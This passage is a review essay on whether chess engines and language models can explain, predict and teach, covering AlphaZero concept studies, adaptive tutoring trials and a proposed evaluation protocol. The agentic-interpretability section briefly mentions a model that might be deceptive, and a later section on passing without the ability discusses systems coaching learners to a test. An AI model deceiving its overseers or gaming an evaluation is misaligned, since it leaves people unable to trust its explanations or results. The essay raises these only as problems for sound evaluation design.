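AlphaZero's choice may also not be the only good move. One grandmaster disputed a pawn move to g4 that the researchers had treated as correct. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many people consider two of Black's replies equally good. Earlier work by McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's network gave one of these replies a probability of 92.8% after one training run and 5.5% after another. These probabilities were measured before any search, but they show that the network can strongly favour one of two roughly equal moves. Some of the grandmasters' improvement could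 therefore come from getting better at guessing which good move AlphaZero would choose. Measuring how much each answer lowered the winning chances, as the Go studies did, would reduce this problem.

A different doubt comes from the Lichess post, whose author suspects that grandmasters often know the relevant idea but miss a critical move several steps later because they can't calculate as well as AlphaZero. The queen sacrifice fits this account, since the appeal of moving the bishop to g5 depends on seeing the sacrifice and judging the position after it. But an hour with the solutions is unlikely to have made a grandmaster better at calculating. The objection therefore weakens the claim that AlphaZero had concepts unknown to people more than it weakens the claim that the grandmasters improved.

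The final test used new positions, so it measured a form of transfer. But these positions came from the same selection process as those in the lesson, and the grandmasters knew that each one contained something worth finding, a hint that players don't get in a tournament. The study did not measure whether the grandmasters remembered the ideas months later or played better because of them.

The journal version describes the human study as preliminary and its result as a proof of concept. Later researchers have sometimes left out that caution. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), for example, describes the work as having identified "machine-specific concepts transferable to humans".

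### Who did the teaching

On its own, AlphaZero did no more for the four players than Leela did for the Go professionals. It supplied the moves and the lines that followed from them, but it did not decide to teach anybody, choose the examples or give reasons, and it had no information about the players.

The researchers did most of a teacher's work. They decided which layers to examine, what would count as a concept, and which concepts and puzzles to keep. They used a student network to test whether the material was learnable, though what is hard for a partly trained AlphaZero to learn may differ from what is hard for a human grandmaster. They made little attempt to fit the lessons to each player.

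The grandmasters had to work out the general idea from a few unlabelled examples. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they expected only experts at this level to manage it, and they suggest that other players might need a different form of teaching. They also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. This would have helped the grandmaster who preferred Be3 to find out what was wrong with that move.

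The method's contribution was to group positions by AlphaZero's internal activity. No experiment with people has yet measured how much this grouping helps by itself. A suitable comparison would give other grandmasters the same number of positions where the two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, but without using concept vectors to group them. If they improved as much as the original grandmasters, the improvement would be due to AlphaZero's surprising moves and the players' study of them.

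Schut and colleagues published the puzzles but not AlphaZero's code or games, which belong to DeepMind. Other researchers could try the method on Leela Chess Zero, whose network is public.

### Putting a machine's ideas into words

Press and Golubev take almost the opposite approach with BinProp, a method that doesn't use the engine's internal activity. A language model proposes chess ideas, called motifs, and writes each one as a short computer program that checks whether the motif is present in a position. BinProp keeps a motif if it occurs more often in 100,000 winning positions than in 100,000 losing ones and does not overlap too much with motifs already kept. The motif "the player to move is ahead in material", for example, occurs in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones.

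To explain a move, BinProp looks for motifs that appear after that move but not after a weaker alternative. Press and Golubev test these motifs on positions the language model has not seen. Some of these positions come after the good move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. Testing on them rules out explanations such as "Black has a pawn on d6", which may be true after the good move without being the reason the move is good.

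A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across three groups of positions: those that keep the advantage, those that follow the weaker move, and those with the later mistake. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when it proposed motifs directly and 29.6% with BinProp, the best result among eight models. Most explanations therefore still failed to apply reliably to closely related positions.

These motifs have readable names and exact definitions, which AlphaZero's concept vectors lack. But the motifs describe differences between positions and may have nothing to do with how the engine chose its move. A concept vector comes from AlphaZero's internal activity, though it too may only correlate with the cause of the move.

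Fifteen titled players compared explanations from BinProp with ones that the same language models wrote directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the preference could be due to chance. Press and Golubev did not test whether the explanations helped anyone choose better moves.

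## Choosing what to teach a particular learner

The grandmasters' lessons did not depend on their answers. A private chess teacher, by contrast, gives a pupil a position, watches what the pupil does and chooses the next position based on that. A program that teaches this way needs a learner model, an estimate of what a pupil knows, misunderstands and is ready to learn.

### Estimate, choose, observe, update

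The program estimates what the learner knows, chooses a position or an explanation, observes the learner's answer, updates its estimate and repeats the process. Bayesian knowledge tracing, a popular method for updating the estimate, treats each skill as known or unknown and each answer as right or wrong.

Suppose a tutor thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana knows to check whether her first rank is guarded. People who have this skill still get 10% of such puzzles wrong (a slip), and people who lack it get 20% right (a lucky guess). If Ana gets a puzzle wrong, Bayes' rule gives

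chance that she has the skill = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.16

The top of the fraction is the chance that she has the skill and slipped. The bottom adds the chance that she lacks it and didn't guess correctly. A right answer would have raised the estimate to 0.87. The tutor then allows for what Ana may have learned from seeing the solution. If people without the skill learn it this way 15% of the time, the estimate after a wrong answer rises from 0.16 to 0.28.

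The estimate depends heavily on the slip rate. In a blitz game, people who know the danger might still overlook it 30% of the time, and the same mistake would then lower the estimate only to 0.36. A tutor that treats blitz blunders like puzzle mistakes will often tell players to study things they already know.

The tutor also has to choose puzzles that help it work out why a pupil made a mistake. Ana and Ben made the same blunder, Ana because she didn't know the checkmate and Ben because he didn't recheck an old plan. Suppose a new pupil makes that blunder too, and the tutor considers the two causes equally likely. It shows the pupil the final position with no clock, which 90% of pupils like Ben would solve but only 20% of pupils like Ana. A right answer raises the chance that the pupil is like Ben to 82%, and a wrong answer lowers it to 11%. A puzzle that both kinds of pupil solve equally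 often would leave the chance at 50%.

### Two large trials of adaptive practice

The best evidence that this loop helps people comes from outside games. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues describe a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. Students rarely write a correct program at the first attempt, often because of a typing error, so ordinary knowledge tracing would have wrongly estimated that no one in the course was learning.

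Their tutor instead estimates each student's starting level, the highest level they can reach and how fast they learn. A language model provides some of the evidence by counting serious attempts at a problem and judging the student's conversations with a chatbot. For example, asking what a variable represents suggests more progress than asking for the answer. The tutor then simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that should teach the student most, and matches the next problem to the difficulty of the first one in that sequence.

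All the students had the same lessons and chatbot. The researchers randomly gave half of them problems chosen adaptively by the tutor and the other half a fixed sequence from easy to hard. On a final written exam without AI, the first group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher. By some estimates that equals six to nine months of schooling, but it would move an average student only from the 50th percentile to about the 56th.

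The results cover 770 of the 1,047 participating students. The rest dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were excluded for other reasons. Dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups. Chung and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to greater engagement, so the adaptive problems may have worked largely by keeping students practising.

A much simpler rule can also adapt practice to the learner. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* describes an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. Students used either an AI tutor or ordinary practice software, and some in each group had to show mastery of a skill before moving on. According to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, students learned slightly more when the AI tutor took them through their mistakes and they then had to answer correctly three times in a row. With the slip and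 guess rates above, three right answers would raise the estimated probability that Ana knows the skill from 60% to over 99%, so the three-in-a-row rule is a reasonable substitute for a detailed learner model when each skill is easy to isolate.

### Why the strongest move can be the wrong lesson

The psychologist Lev Vygotsky introduced the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what learners can do alone and what they can do with help. A beginner who already sees every one-move checkmate learns little from another, and can't follow a sacrifice whose benefit comes ten moves later. A two-move checkmate with a hint may be about right. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, points out that Vygotsky meant guidance from an adult or a more capable peer. The idea therefore covers the guidance learners get as well as the difficulty of the task.

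An engine's first choice can easily fall outside this zone, because its value depends on moves the player often won't find. Suppose move A wins against any defence, but only if the player follows it with a difficult sacrifice. Players at this level find the sacrifice 30% of the time and otherwise lose, so A scores 0.30 on average. Move B gives a small, simple advantage, and they average 0.60 from there. Stockfish recommends A, but these players would do better with B.

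*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* turns this into a method for choosing which chess move to recommend. The researchers trained a network on 256 million positions from human games to predict the moves and final result for a player of a given rating. Their adviser recommends the move with the best predicted result if the player continues alone. In simulated games with one piece of advice, its recommendations beat Stockfish's by over two percentage points for players rated 800, but only by about 0.3 points for players rated 2400. With frequent advice, Stockfish's moves worked better because players also had the engine's help with later moves.

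The researchers then tested single recommendations on 20 people, who played 600 games in total. Each game began just after a move by Stockfish, the new adviser or a human. People rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the new adviser's moves. In the weakest group, the win rate was more than 35 percentage points higher than after Stockfish's moves. Among the strongest players there was no difference. These gaps are much larger than ordinary games would produce, because the researchers selected positions where their model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points.

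The experiment measured results in the current game, not whether anyone learned. The most useful advice during a game may be a poor lesson, because an adviser that always steers a player away from sacrifices will never teach the player to make one. Move A could be the better lesson if the player can understand the sacrifice with one hint. A tutor therefore has to estimate both what the player will do now and what they could do next month.

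A player's own mistakes are another source of lessons. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) suggests comparing a personal model of the player with a general model of human play. If the personal model gives a blunder a 40% probability and the general model gives it 15%, the player makes that mistake unusually often and can probably fix it, since other people usually avoid it. This is a sensible way to choose lessons, but the evidence for it is about how well the models predict moves, not whether players learn.

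### Choosing puzzles from 1.5 billion attempts

In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) used records of past practice to try to learn which puzzles to give people. Chess.com, a large commercial chess site, supplied the records, which cover 3.1 million users, 441,113 puzzles and more than 1.5 billion attempts from March 2021 to March 2022.

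The comparison was Chess.com's own rule, which picks a random puzzle rated within 200 points of the player's puzzle rating and lowers that range after each consecutive failure. After four failures in a row, it offers puzzles rated 200 to 600 points below the player's rating.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward to maximise. Nie and colleagues used

reward = (correct moves / total moves) × e^(0.002 × (puzzle rating − player rating))

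A player who fully solves a puzzle at their own level earns a reward of 1. Solving one rated 200 points higher earns 1.49, and finding half of the harder puzzle's moves earns 0.75. The program uses a player's recent history to give every puzzle a probability of coming next. During training, it learns to favour puzzles that led to more reward than expected, without departing too far from Chess.com's choices.

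The researchers estimated the program's results by reweighting the old records, without trying it on players. If the program was twice as likely as Chess.com to choose a puzzle, the reward from that puzzle counted double. The researchers limited these weights to between 0.1 and 10. The table shows the estimated total reward over 32 puzzles.

| Player's puzzle rating | Chess.com's rule | Learned program |
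|---|---|---|
| 100–600 | 16.9 | 57.4 |
| 600–1000 | 19.5 | 39.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 15.3 | 16.0 |
| Above 1500 | 13.5 | 13.6 |

The differences are statistically significant only for players rated below 1000. The largest difference is also implausibly large. Chess.com's rule never offers a puzzle rated more than 200 points above the player, so nobody could earn more than 1.49 per puzzle, or about 48 over 32 puzzles. Unless the rule was often not followed, the reweighting must have exaggerated the program's results for the weakest players.

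A high reward would not prove that the puzzles teach well, either. The reward measures how well people solve the puzzles they receive, so a program could increase it by finding puzzles that are easier than their ratings suggest. Nie and colleagues did not measure whether players improved later. They thought a randomised trial would be ideal, but that recruiting enough players would be hard and a difference would take a long time to appear.

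Language models set up to imitate eight expert players also rated the two sets of puzzles. The models rated the program's puzzles slightly more fun and slightly harder for the player, but gave both sets the same score for informativeness, 75.11 out of 100. The experts themselves rated only a small sample of puzzles, which was used to set up the models.

### Judging how hard a question is for people

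Chess.com can rate a puzzle by recording who solves it. A tutor that writes its own exercises has no such record and must estimate their difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 21 language models can do this, using more than 4,000 questions from four exams. The models were given each question with its correct answer and estimated how difficult it was. The researchers compared these estimates with difficulty levels based on real students' answers.

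They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the questions in the same order of difficulty and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Exam | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Average of 21 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| SAT maths | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.28 |

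GPT-4.1 had the best average, and the newer GPT-5 did worse. The leading models tended to underestimate difficulty, and their estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. One likely reason is that the questions are easy for the models. On the medical exam, more than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions that people found hardest.

Telling a model to act as a weak student hardly changed its answers. GPT-5's score on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, and GPT-4.1's score on SAT reading and writing rose from 88.8% to 91.5%. Averaging a model's difficulty estimates across a neutral prompt and prompts for weak, average and strong students worked better, raising GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47. Li and colleagues think the averaging cancelled out random errors and that the models had not successfully imitated students.

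Other methods have done better. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had language models play classrooms of named students with different abilities, then estimated each question's difficulty from the simulated answers using a statistical model much like the Elo formula. For maths questions from a US national assessment, the estimates correlated with real results at 0.75 to 0.82, depending on the school year. Gemma was weaker at maths than the other models but gave better predictions, which fits the idea that a model's own ability can make its predictions worse.

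These correlations may not carry over to other subjects. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reports mixed results across tests, including a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions on which ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty. Simulated students also tend to be too alike, which makes the estimates unreliable, especially for easy questions.

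GPT-5 is the newest model that Li and colleagues tested, so later ones may do better, although more capable models did not reliably do better in their study. Examples of students' mistakes might also have helped, but the researchers did not give the models any. For chess, Maia's predictions of human mistakes are probably a better basis for estimating difficulty than a strong model's simulation of a weak player.

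### Agentic interpretability

A language model can also learn about a person by talking to them. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose using this to help people understand AI models. Traditional interpretability methods examine a model's internal workings directly, for example with linear probes. In agentic interpretability, the model takes an active part in explaining itself. The proposal has three components:

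- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that the user did not request.
- The explanation develops over a conversation of several turns.
- The model builds a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and the user builds a picture of how the model works.

The main claimed advantage of these conversations is that the model can fit its explanation to the user. Without information about the user, the model has to guess what they need or write a long explanation that covers everything. Kim and colleagues also hope the conversations will help people keep up with increasingly capable models and learn ideas that no human has had yet.

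The paper reports no experiment, but one of its examples is a hypothetical chess tutor that extends the AlphaZero study, which Been Kim also worked on. A future AlphaZero that could hold a conversation might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with quiet positions. It could then introduce a new concept in small steps, make puzzles for that player and answer questions.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may miss important parts of a model's behaviour, so they consider other methods better suited to high-stakes safety checks, particularly if the model might be deceptive. They also note that the approach depends on the model's cooperation, and that even a cooperative model may be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Its representation of the user may also change its behaviour in subtle, unwanted ways.

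Evaluation is also difficult because the user's replies help create the explanation. Two people who start with the same question may have very different conversations, which makes it hard to run controlled comparisons or repeat experiments. Researchers also can't directly measure a person's understanding of the model. They can test whether the person correctly predicts what the model will do in new cases or, for a chess concept, whether the person's rating rises.

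Tests with people are expensive, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of users while developing a method. The exam results are a reason for caution, because if a model playing a beginner can already answer correctly, almost any explanation will appear to work.

### Trials with chess players

Few controlled trials of adaptive tutors for chess or Go seem to exist. The clearest one for chess tested how much control learners should have over the help they receive. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani recruited 216 chess-club members, about half of them aged 18 or younger, for 12 weeks of online training. *AI-Enabled Chess Training* describes their platform, where everyone played an engine set to their level. At critical moments, the platform alerted players that there was a best move to find, without revealing it. After they moved, it either confirmed that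 they had found the best move or showed and explained it.

The researchers randomly gave some players an extra button that revealed the best move at any time. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that players with the button improved by 30% over the 12 weeks, compared with 64% for those without it. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games. Their requests for the best move rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last, even though many knew they were relying on the button too much. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?* reports that the difference between the groups remained in tests weeks after the training ended.

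Help did the most damage on positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, and had little effect on very easy or very hard ones. This finding supports the idea of a zone of proximal development, but is less certain than the main result because players chose when to press the button. The button also weakens the learner model, because a tutor cannot infer a player's skill from a correct move that the platform has just revealed.

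Both groups learned more than club members who did not use the platform, but Glessmer does not say that those members were randomly chosen for comparison. Since both groups played an engine matched to their level, the trial doesn't show whether adapting to the player helped. Testing that would require a third group with the same alerts but an opponent that did not adapt.

AI Central's *Experience Beats Analysis* mentions a more direct test, a randomised experiment at the University of British Columbia. Lessons based on players' own mistakes reportedly worked better than generic ones, but the article gives no figures.

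Companies make larger claims on weaker evidence. The same article repeats the claim that students of Caissa, an Indian coaching platform, have gained nearly 900 Elo points in under a year. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how much they would have gained anyway, and beginners often improve quickly. Chess.com reports in *New Study Reveals How to Best Improve on Chess.com* that beginners who paid for a subscription gained 49 more rating points than those who did not, but people who pay are probably keener to improve.

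*Not All Practice Is Created Equal*, a study of 44,213 Chess.com players, found that deliberate practice was linked to more improvement per hour than playing games, though players spent over 90% of their time on games. Players chose how to practise, so the link may partly reflect other differences between them, such as how keen they were.

Some commercial tools model the learner very little. According to AI Central, DecodeChess explains engine moves in words but gives the same kind of explanation for a player's two-hundredth game as for the first. Aimchess finds recurring weaknesses across many games, such as missed forks, but not the reasoning behind them. A human coach can ask what the player was thinking. Ben would say he thought his bishop still covered d1, and the coach would then know what to teach him.

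## Combining the parts into one test, and what a pass would show

No published experiment seems to have tested one system on all three demands with the same learners. The protocol proposed below combines methods from the studies already described. It uses chess, where Stockfish can check the moves and a model such as Maia-3 provides a standard for the predictions.

### The protocol

The learners are club players rated between 1000 and 1600, each with at least 100 past games for the system to study. Each learner goes through five steps:

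1. The system plays three games against the learner.
2. After each game it wins, the system explains which moment decided the game and why its own moves there were good.
3. The system records a probability for every legal move in 100 new positions. The learner then chooses a move in each position without seeing the predictions.
4. The system teaches the learner for six hours over three weeks.
5. The researchers switch the system off. The learner takes a test alone the next day and another six weeks later.

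The researchers check every claim in the explanations with an engine, and change the positions to test whether the reasons are faithful. For an idea that a machine has and people may lack, Kim and colleagues suggest a further test, in which a person predicts whether the machine would find the idea in new positions. A learner who understands the system's concept of an "unsafe king" should be able to pick out most of the positions that the system would label this way.

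The predictions must be more accurate than those of a model given only the learner's rating. Some of the 100 positions should distinguish between the possible causes of a mistake, as the untimed exercise would for Ana and Ben.

The closest model for the last two steps is the experiment in *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). In it, 2,383 people took a test with questions in the style of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took a second test. Former exam writers composed new questions for both tests. The tutors saw each student's mistakes on the first test but never saw the second. The researchers randomized which test came first, so that an easier second test could not be mistaken for learning. A chess version would need three tests of similar difficulty, given in random order.

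Learners have to take these tests without the system because help can hide a lack of learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial with about 1,000 high-school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' performance in maths practice by 48%, but those who had used it then did 17% worse than a control group in an exam without it. The test six weeks later is needed because Northcutt and colleagues tested people only straight after the lesson, so nobody knows how long their gains lasted.

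### What each comparison group rules out

People who go through all this might improve for reasons that have little to do with the system's teaching. Four comparison groups help separate these reasons. Everyone plays the three games, answers the 100 positions and takes the same tests, and only the six hours of study differ between groups.

| Group | What learners do for six hours | Rival explanation it addresses |
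|---|---|---|
| Self-study | Solve ordinary puzzles and check the answers | Practice alone caused the gain |
| Engine lines only | Study the positions the system would have chosen for them, with engine lines and empty remarks | Good examples or extra attention caused it |
| Lessons for a different learner | Take live lessons that the system planned for another player with the same rating | Advice that suits anyone caused it |
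| Human coach | Take live lessons from an experienced coach | If the system fails: nobody could have taught much in six hours |

The self-study group provides a comparison that the GRE experiment lacked. In that experiment, people with AI tutors gained 6.15 percentage points more than people who watched unrelated videos, or between one and two extra correct answers out of 27. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that only practised, so they can't separate the benefit of the tutor from the benefit of doing GRE questions for an hour.

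The engine-lines group sees the positions the system chose for each learner, but not its reasons. The empty remarks control for extra attention, as in the experiment on forks and pins. If this group does as well as the group with full lessons, the explanations added nothing measurable.

Learners in the mismatched group can ask questions and get answers, but the system has studied another player's games. Pairing players by rating keeps the lessons from being obviously too easy or too hard. There is some evidence that fitting practice to the learner helps. In *Adaptive Scaffolding for Cognitive Engagement in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (2026), two groups of students started at similar levels, but those whose tutor used Bayesian knowledge tracing to adapt to them averaged 72.3 on the final test, compared with 65.7 for the control group.

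The human coaches serve as what King calls a positive control, which shows whether an experiment can detect an effect. If the coaches' pupils don't improve either, the lessons may be too short or the test too crude. The team should recruit many coaches, because with only two or three, the comparison would depend on how good those few are. The GRE experiment may have had this problem. Its main comparison of AI and human tutors, which accounted for people sharing a tutor, had only 1.59 degrees of freedom, a sign that it relied on very few independent tutors. The human tutors also spoke over video while the AI tutors typed, so the experiment compared two media as well as two kinds of teacher.

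### How many learners the test needs

Suppose the researchers measure each learner's gain in rating points, and these gains have a standard deviation of 100 points within each group. The number of people needed in each of two groups is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference to detect)²

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so a useless lesson would appear to make a difference in only 5% of experiments. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a difference of 50 points, n = 2 × 7.84 × 4, or about 63 people per group.

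| Difference between groups | People per group |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 63 |
| 29 points | 187 |
| 20 points | 392 |
| 15 points | about 700 |

The smaller differences are realistic. A gap of 29 points would be 0.29 standard deviations, about the size of the benefit in *Adaptive Scaffolding*. A gap of 15 points would match the 0.15 standard deviations that students gained from adaptive problems in the Taipei Python course. The comparison with mismatched lessons is therefore likely to need the most people, and an experiment with 63 people per group could easily miss a real benefit of fitting the lessons to the learner.

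Making four comparisons also increases the chance of at least one false success. Dividing the 5% threshold by four to correct for this raises the first number in the formula from 1.96 to 2.50. Detecting a 50-point difference then requires 90 people per group instead of 63. About a quarter of the students in the Taipei course did not reach the final analysis. Allowing for the same loss here gives 120 people per group, or 600 across the five groups.

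Showing that the system teaches as well as a human coach takes even more people. King warns that "no significant difference" is not evidence of equivalence, since a small experiment will often find no difference between a good teacher and a poor one. The researchers have to decide in advance how large a gap would matter, then show that the real gap is smaller. Northcutt and colleagues set this limit at a quarter of a standard deviation, or 4.09 percentage points. The AI tutors' average gain was 0.58 points below the human tutors', with a 90% confidence interval from −2.18 to 1.03, which is inside the limit. When they analysed the maths and verbal questions separately, they established equivalence for the maths questions but not for the verbal ones. In the chess test, a quarter of a standard deviation is 25 rating points. If the system and the coaches were equally good, the test would need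 about 274 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The assumed standard deviation of 100 also requires a long enough test. If a player solves about half the puzzles, a score on 100 of them varies by chance with a standard deviation of about five puzzles, which is 35 points on the Elo scale. A gain is the difference between two such scores, so chance alone gives it a standard deviation of about 49 points. With 25 puzzles per test, that would rise to 98 points, leaving almost no room within the assumed 100 for real differences in how much people improve.

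Using language models as learners would be much cheaper, but it could give the wrong answer. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, o3 played perfectly with the machine's descriptions when the opponent stayed on the main line, but people did not. When the opponent could leave that line, o3 still did better with the machine's descriptions than with the chess manual's, while people did better with the manual's.

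### Why the parts need separate results

A single overall score would hide differences that matter to users. Suppose one system scores 90 out of 100 for explanation, 60 for prediction and 30 for teaching, and another scores 30, 60 and 90. Both average 60. The first would suit an analyst who wants to know why a move is good. The second is the better teacher, but it often gives false reasons, so a player should not rely on its explanations of unfamiliar positions. King recommends reporting such dimensions separately for the same reason.

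Together, the results can also show where a system goes wrong. If it predicts a learner's mistakes well but its lessons work no better than mismatched ones, it probably isn't using its predictions, much like the language models that predicted an opponent's moves but failed to respond to them. If it teaches well but predicts poorly, its advice is probably good for players in general.

In practice, the parts can give conflicting results. Northcutt and colleagues had 51 expert tutors compare lesson plans and practice problems written by different models. Some models that did poorly in these comparisons still produced learning gains similar to those of human tutors. Averaging the experts' opinions with the students' gains into one score would have hidden this difference.

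The researchers should publish their criteria before they begin, because a team with a dozen measurements can almost always find one that looks like a success. A reasonable requirement for teaching is that the system's own learners score higher than the self-study, engine-lines and mismatched groups on the test six weeks later.

### Passing without the ability

Even in a well-run experiment, a system with access to the final test's format can coach people for the test. Test positions usually contain something to find, so learners who come to expect a sacrifice in every position will score higher without playing better. The test should include quiet positions and positions where the tempting sacrifice fails, and learners should also play some ordinary games.

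A stricter test uses a topic that the lessons did not cover. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) did this in British schools, where human tutors supervised an AI tutor and approved its messages. After help from the supervised AI tutor, 66.2% of students answered the first question of the next unit correctly, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor working alone. The uncertainty range for the difference is −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the difference may be due to chance.

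A system could also beat self-study by giving everyone the same generic advice, without using any information about the individual. For example, "Before every move, look at all the checks and captures your opponent could make" would help almost anyone in this rating range. But these lessons would do no better than the mismatched ones, so comparing the two would show that the advice was generic.

False reasons are harder to catch, because they can lead to good moves. Suppose a system warns a beginner never to advance the g-pawn because the pawn is "the king's only defender". The reason is wrong, but the beginner will avoid Fool's Mate and may do better on the test. Strong players can catch some of these errors by rating the system's advice. For *StudentSim* (2026), competitive chess players rated tutors' responses for accuracy, guidance and personalisation without knowing which tutor wrote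 them. But such ratings don't show whether a learner has picked up a false rule. To check that, the test needs positions where following the rule leads to a bad move, such as one where advancing the g-pawn is the only defence.

A learner's gains may also come entirely from their own practice. In the GRE experiment's maths sessions, students whose AI tutor replied faster sent more messages, students who sent more messages solved more practice problems correctly, and those who solved more gained more. Northcutt and colleagues found these links in an exploratory analysis, and the links did not hold for the verbal sessions. If they are causal, part of a tutor's value is that it keeps people practising. This is a real teaching skill that good human coaches share, but a system could have it without knowing much about chess. Researchers should record how many positions each person works through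 and compare people who did similar amounts, although this comparison is only suggestive because keener people practise more.

The people who run the system may also do some of its work. Researchers had to edit MIPlain's rules into readable text and choose which of AlphaZero's concepts to teach. King proposes recording every human intervention and judging each by its importance. Restarting a crashed program hardly matters, but a person who replaces a confusing explanation with a better one has done part of the teaching.

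### Understanding without being able to teach

If a system wins and predicts well but its learners don't improve, whether this counts against its understanding depends on the kind of understanding we mean. Philosophers distinguish understanding how to do something from understanding why something is so. A baseball player can know how to catch a fly ball without being able to explain how. Similarly, a grandmaster may see at a glance that a sacrifice works without being able to explain why. If understanding chess is a skill of this kind, Stockfish has a great deal of it, and its inability to teach doesn't count against it.

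Understanding why a sacrifice works seems more closely tied to explanation. Hannon (2019) argues in *What's the Point of Understanding?* that people say someone "understands" mainly to pick out those who can give good explanations. Nobody can work everything out alone, so it helps to have a word for people worth asking. On this account, a player with no explanation at all for a sacrifice doesn't understand why it works.

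The obvious objection is that people can understand things they cannot tell anyone. Hannon imagines Barney, who can neither speak nor write but saw what happened and understands why there is milk on the floor. Hannon replies that Barney must at least be able to explain it to himself. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can also explain things to himself. Hannon accepts that, on this view, infants do not understand why things happen, even when their behaviour shows some awareness of it.

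Khalifa's *The Role of Explanation in Understanding* sets out the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that people can understand why something is so without having an explanation of it, even for themselves. Lipton identified understanding with the knowledge that explanations usually provide, such as what caused something or why it had to happen. People can sometimes get that knowledge in other ways, for example by handling a physical model or following a deduction that explains nothing.

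In a chess version of the deduction case, a player in an endgame checks every legal move and finds that all but one lose. The player now knows that the remaining move is necessary, but can't say what makes it special.

Khalifa accepts that such cases involve some understanding, but replies that there is always an explanation that would provide the same understanding and more. A player who knows that the move keeps the enemy king away from the pawns knows both that it was necessary and why, and could find a similar move in another endgame. For Khalifa, explanation is the ideal against which people measure other kinds of understanding. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, takes the stricter view that understanding why something happens, at least in science, consists in grasping a correct explanation of it.

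Even Strevens's view does not make teaching necessary for understanding. Someone can grasp an explanation but fail to get it across to a particular beginner, because that also takes patience and a good model of the learner. Hannon adds that someone who explains things well in a primary-school classroom may not do so at a meeting of experts, and the reverse is surely true too. Muggleton and colleagues require a positive explanatory effect, but only for Michie's top grade of machine learning.

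A failure to teach is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the second step of the protocol helps interpret it. A system whose explanations are true and faithful, but whose learners don't improve, is probably a poor teacher. If a system can't give a correct reason in any form, even by demonstrating variations on the board, that would be good evidence that it doesn't understand why its moves work, however well it plays. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* sets a similar standard for science, where a scientist must be able to communicate what they know as well as predict and handle something.

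### Teaching without understanding

A pass also has more than one possible interpretation, because a book can teach without understanding anything. In *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, the lowest-rated students raised their average score from 0.396 to 0.494 with descriptions from the chess manual.

One reply is that the manual's author does understand chess, and the book only passes that understanding on. A language model may also only pass on other people's understanding, since it was probably trained on many chess manuals. A team could test this by running the protocol with a newly invented game. No manuals would exist for that game, so a system that still taught well would have had to work out the useful ideas itself.

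An ordinary book also can't respond to its reader by asking Ben what he was thinking, or by pointing out that two of Ana's answers contradict each other. A very long book could in principle do this by directing readers to different pages, but with ten possible replies at each of 30 points in a lesson, it would need 10^30 routes. A system that responds sensibly throughout must be using something more general than a list of prepared answers.

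That still may not amount to understanding. In John Searle's thought experiment, a man in a room answers questions in Chinese by following written rules for handling symbols. People outside think he understands Chinese, but he doesn't know a word of it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) discusses this alongside a more recent argument that language models follow statistical patterns in text rather than the rules that make one statement a reason for another. On that view, a system might teach people what a pin is without understanding why a pinned piece can't safely move.

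Defenders of machine understanding can answer by looking inside the system. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that language models can have several kinds of understanding, each based on an identifiable internal mechanism. One is an internal representation of the current state of the world, which in chess would include the position on the board. If researchers found such a representation and showed that changing it changed the system's moves and explanations, the comparison with a book would be much weaker. Anyone who thinks that understanding requires consciousness could still compare the system to Searle's room, since no test of moves, explanations or pupils can settle whether it does.

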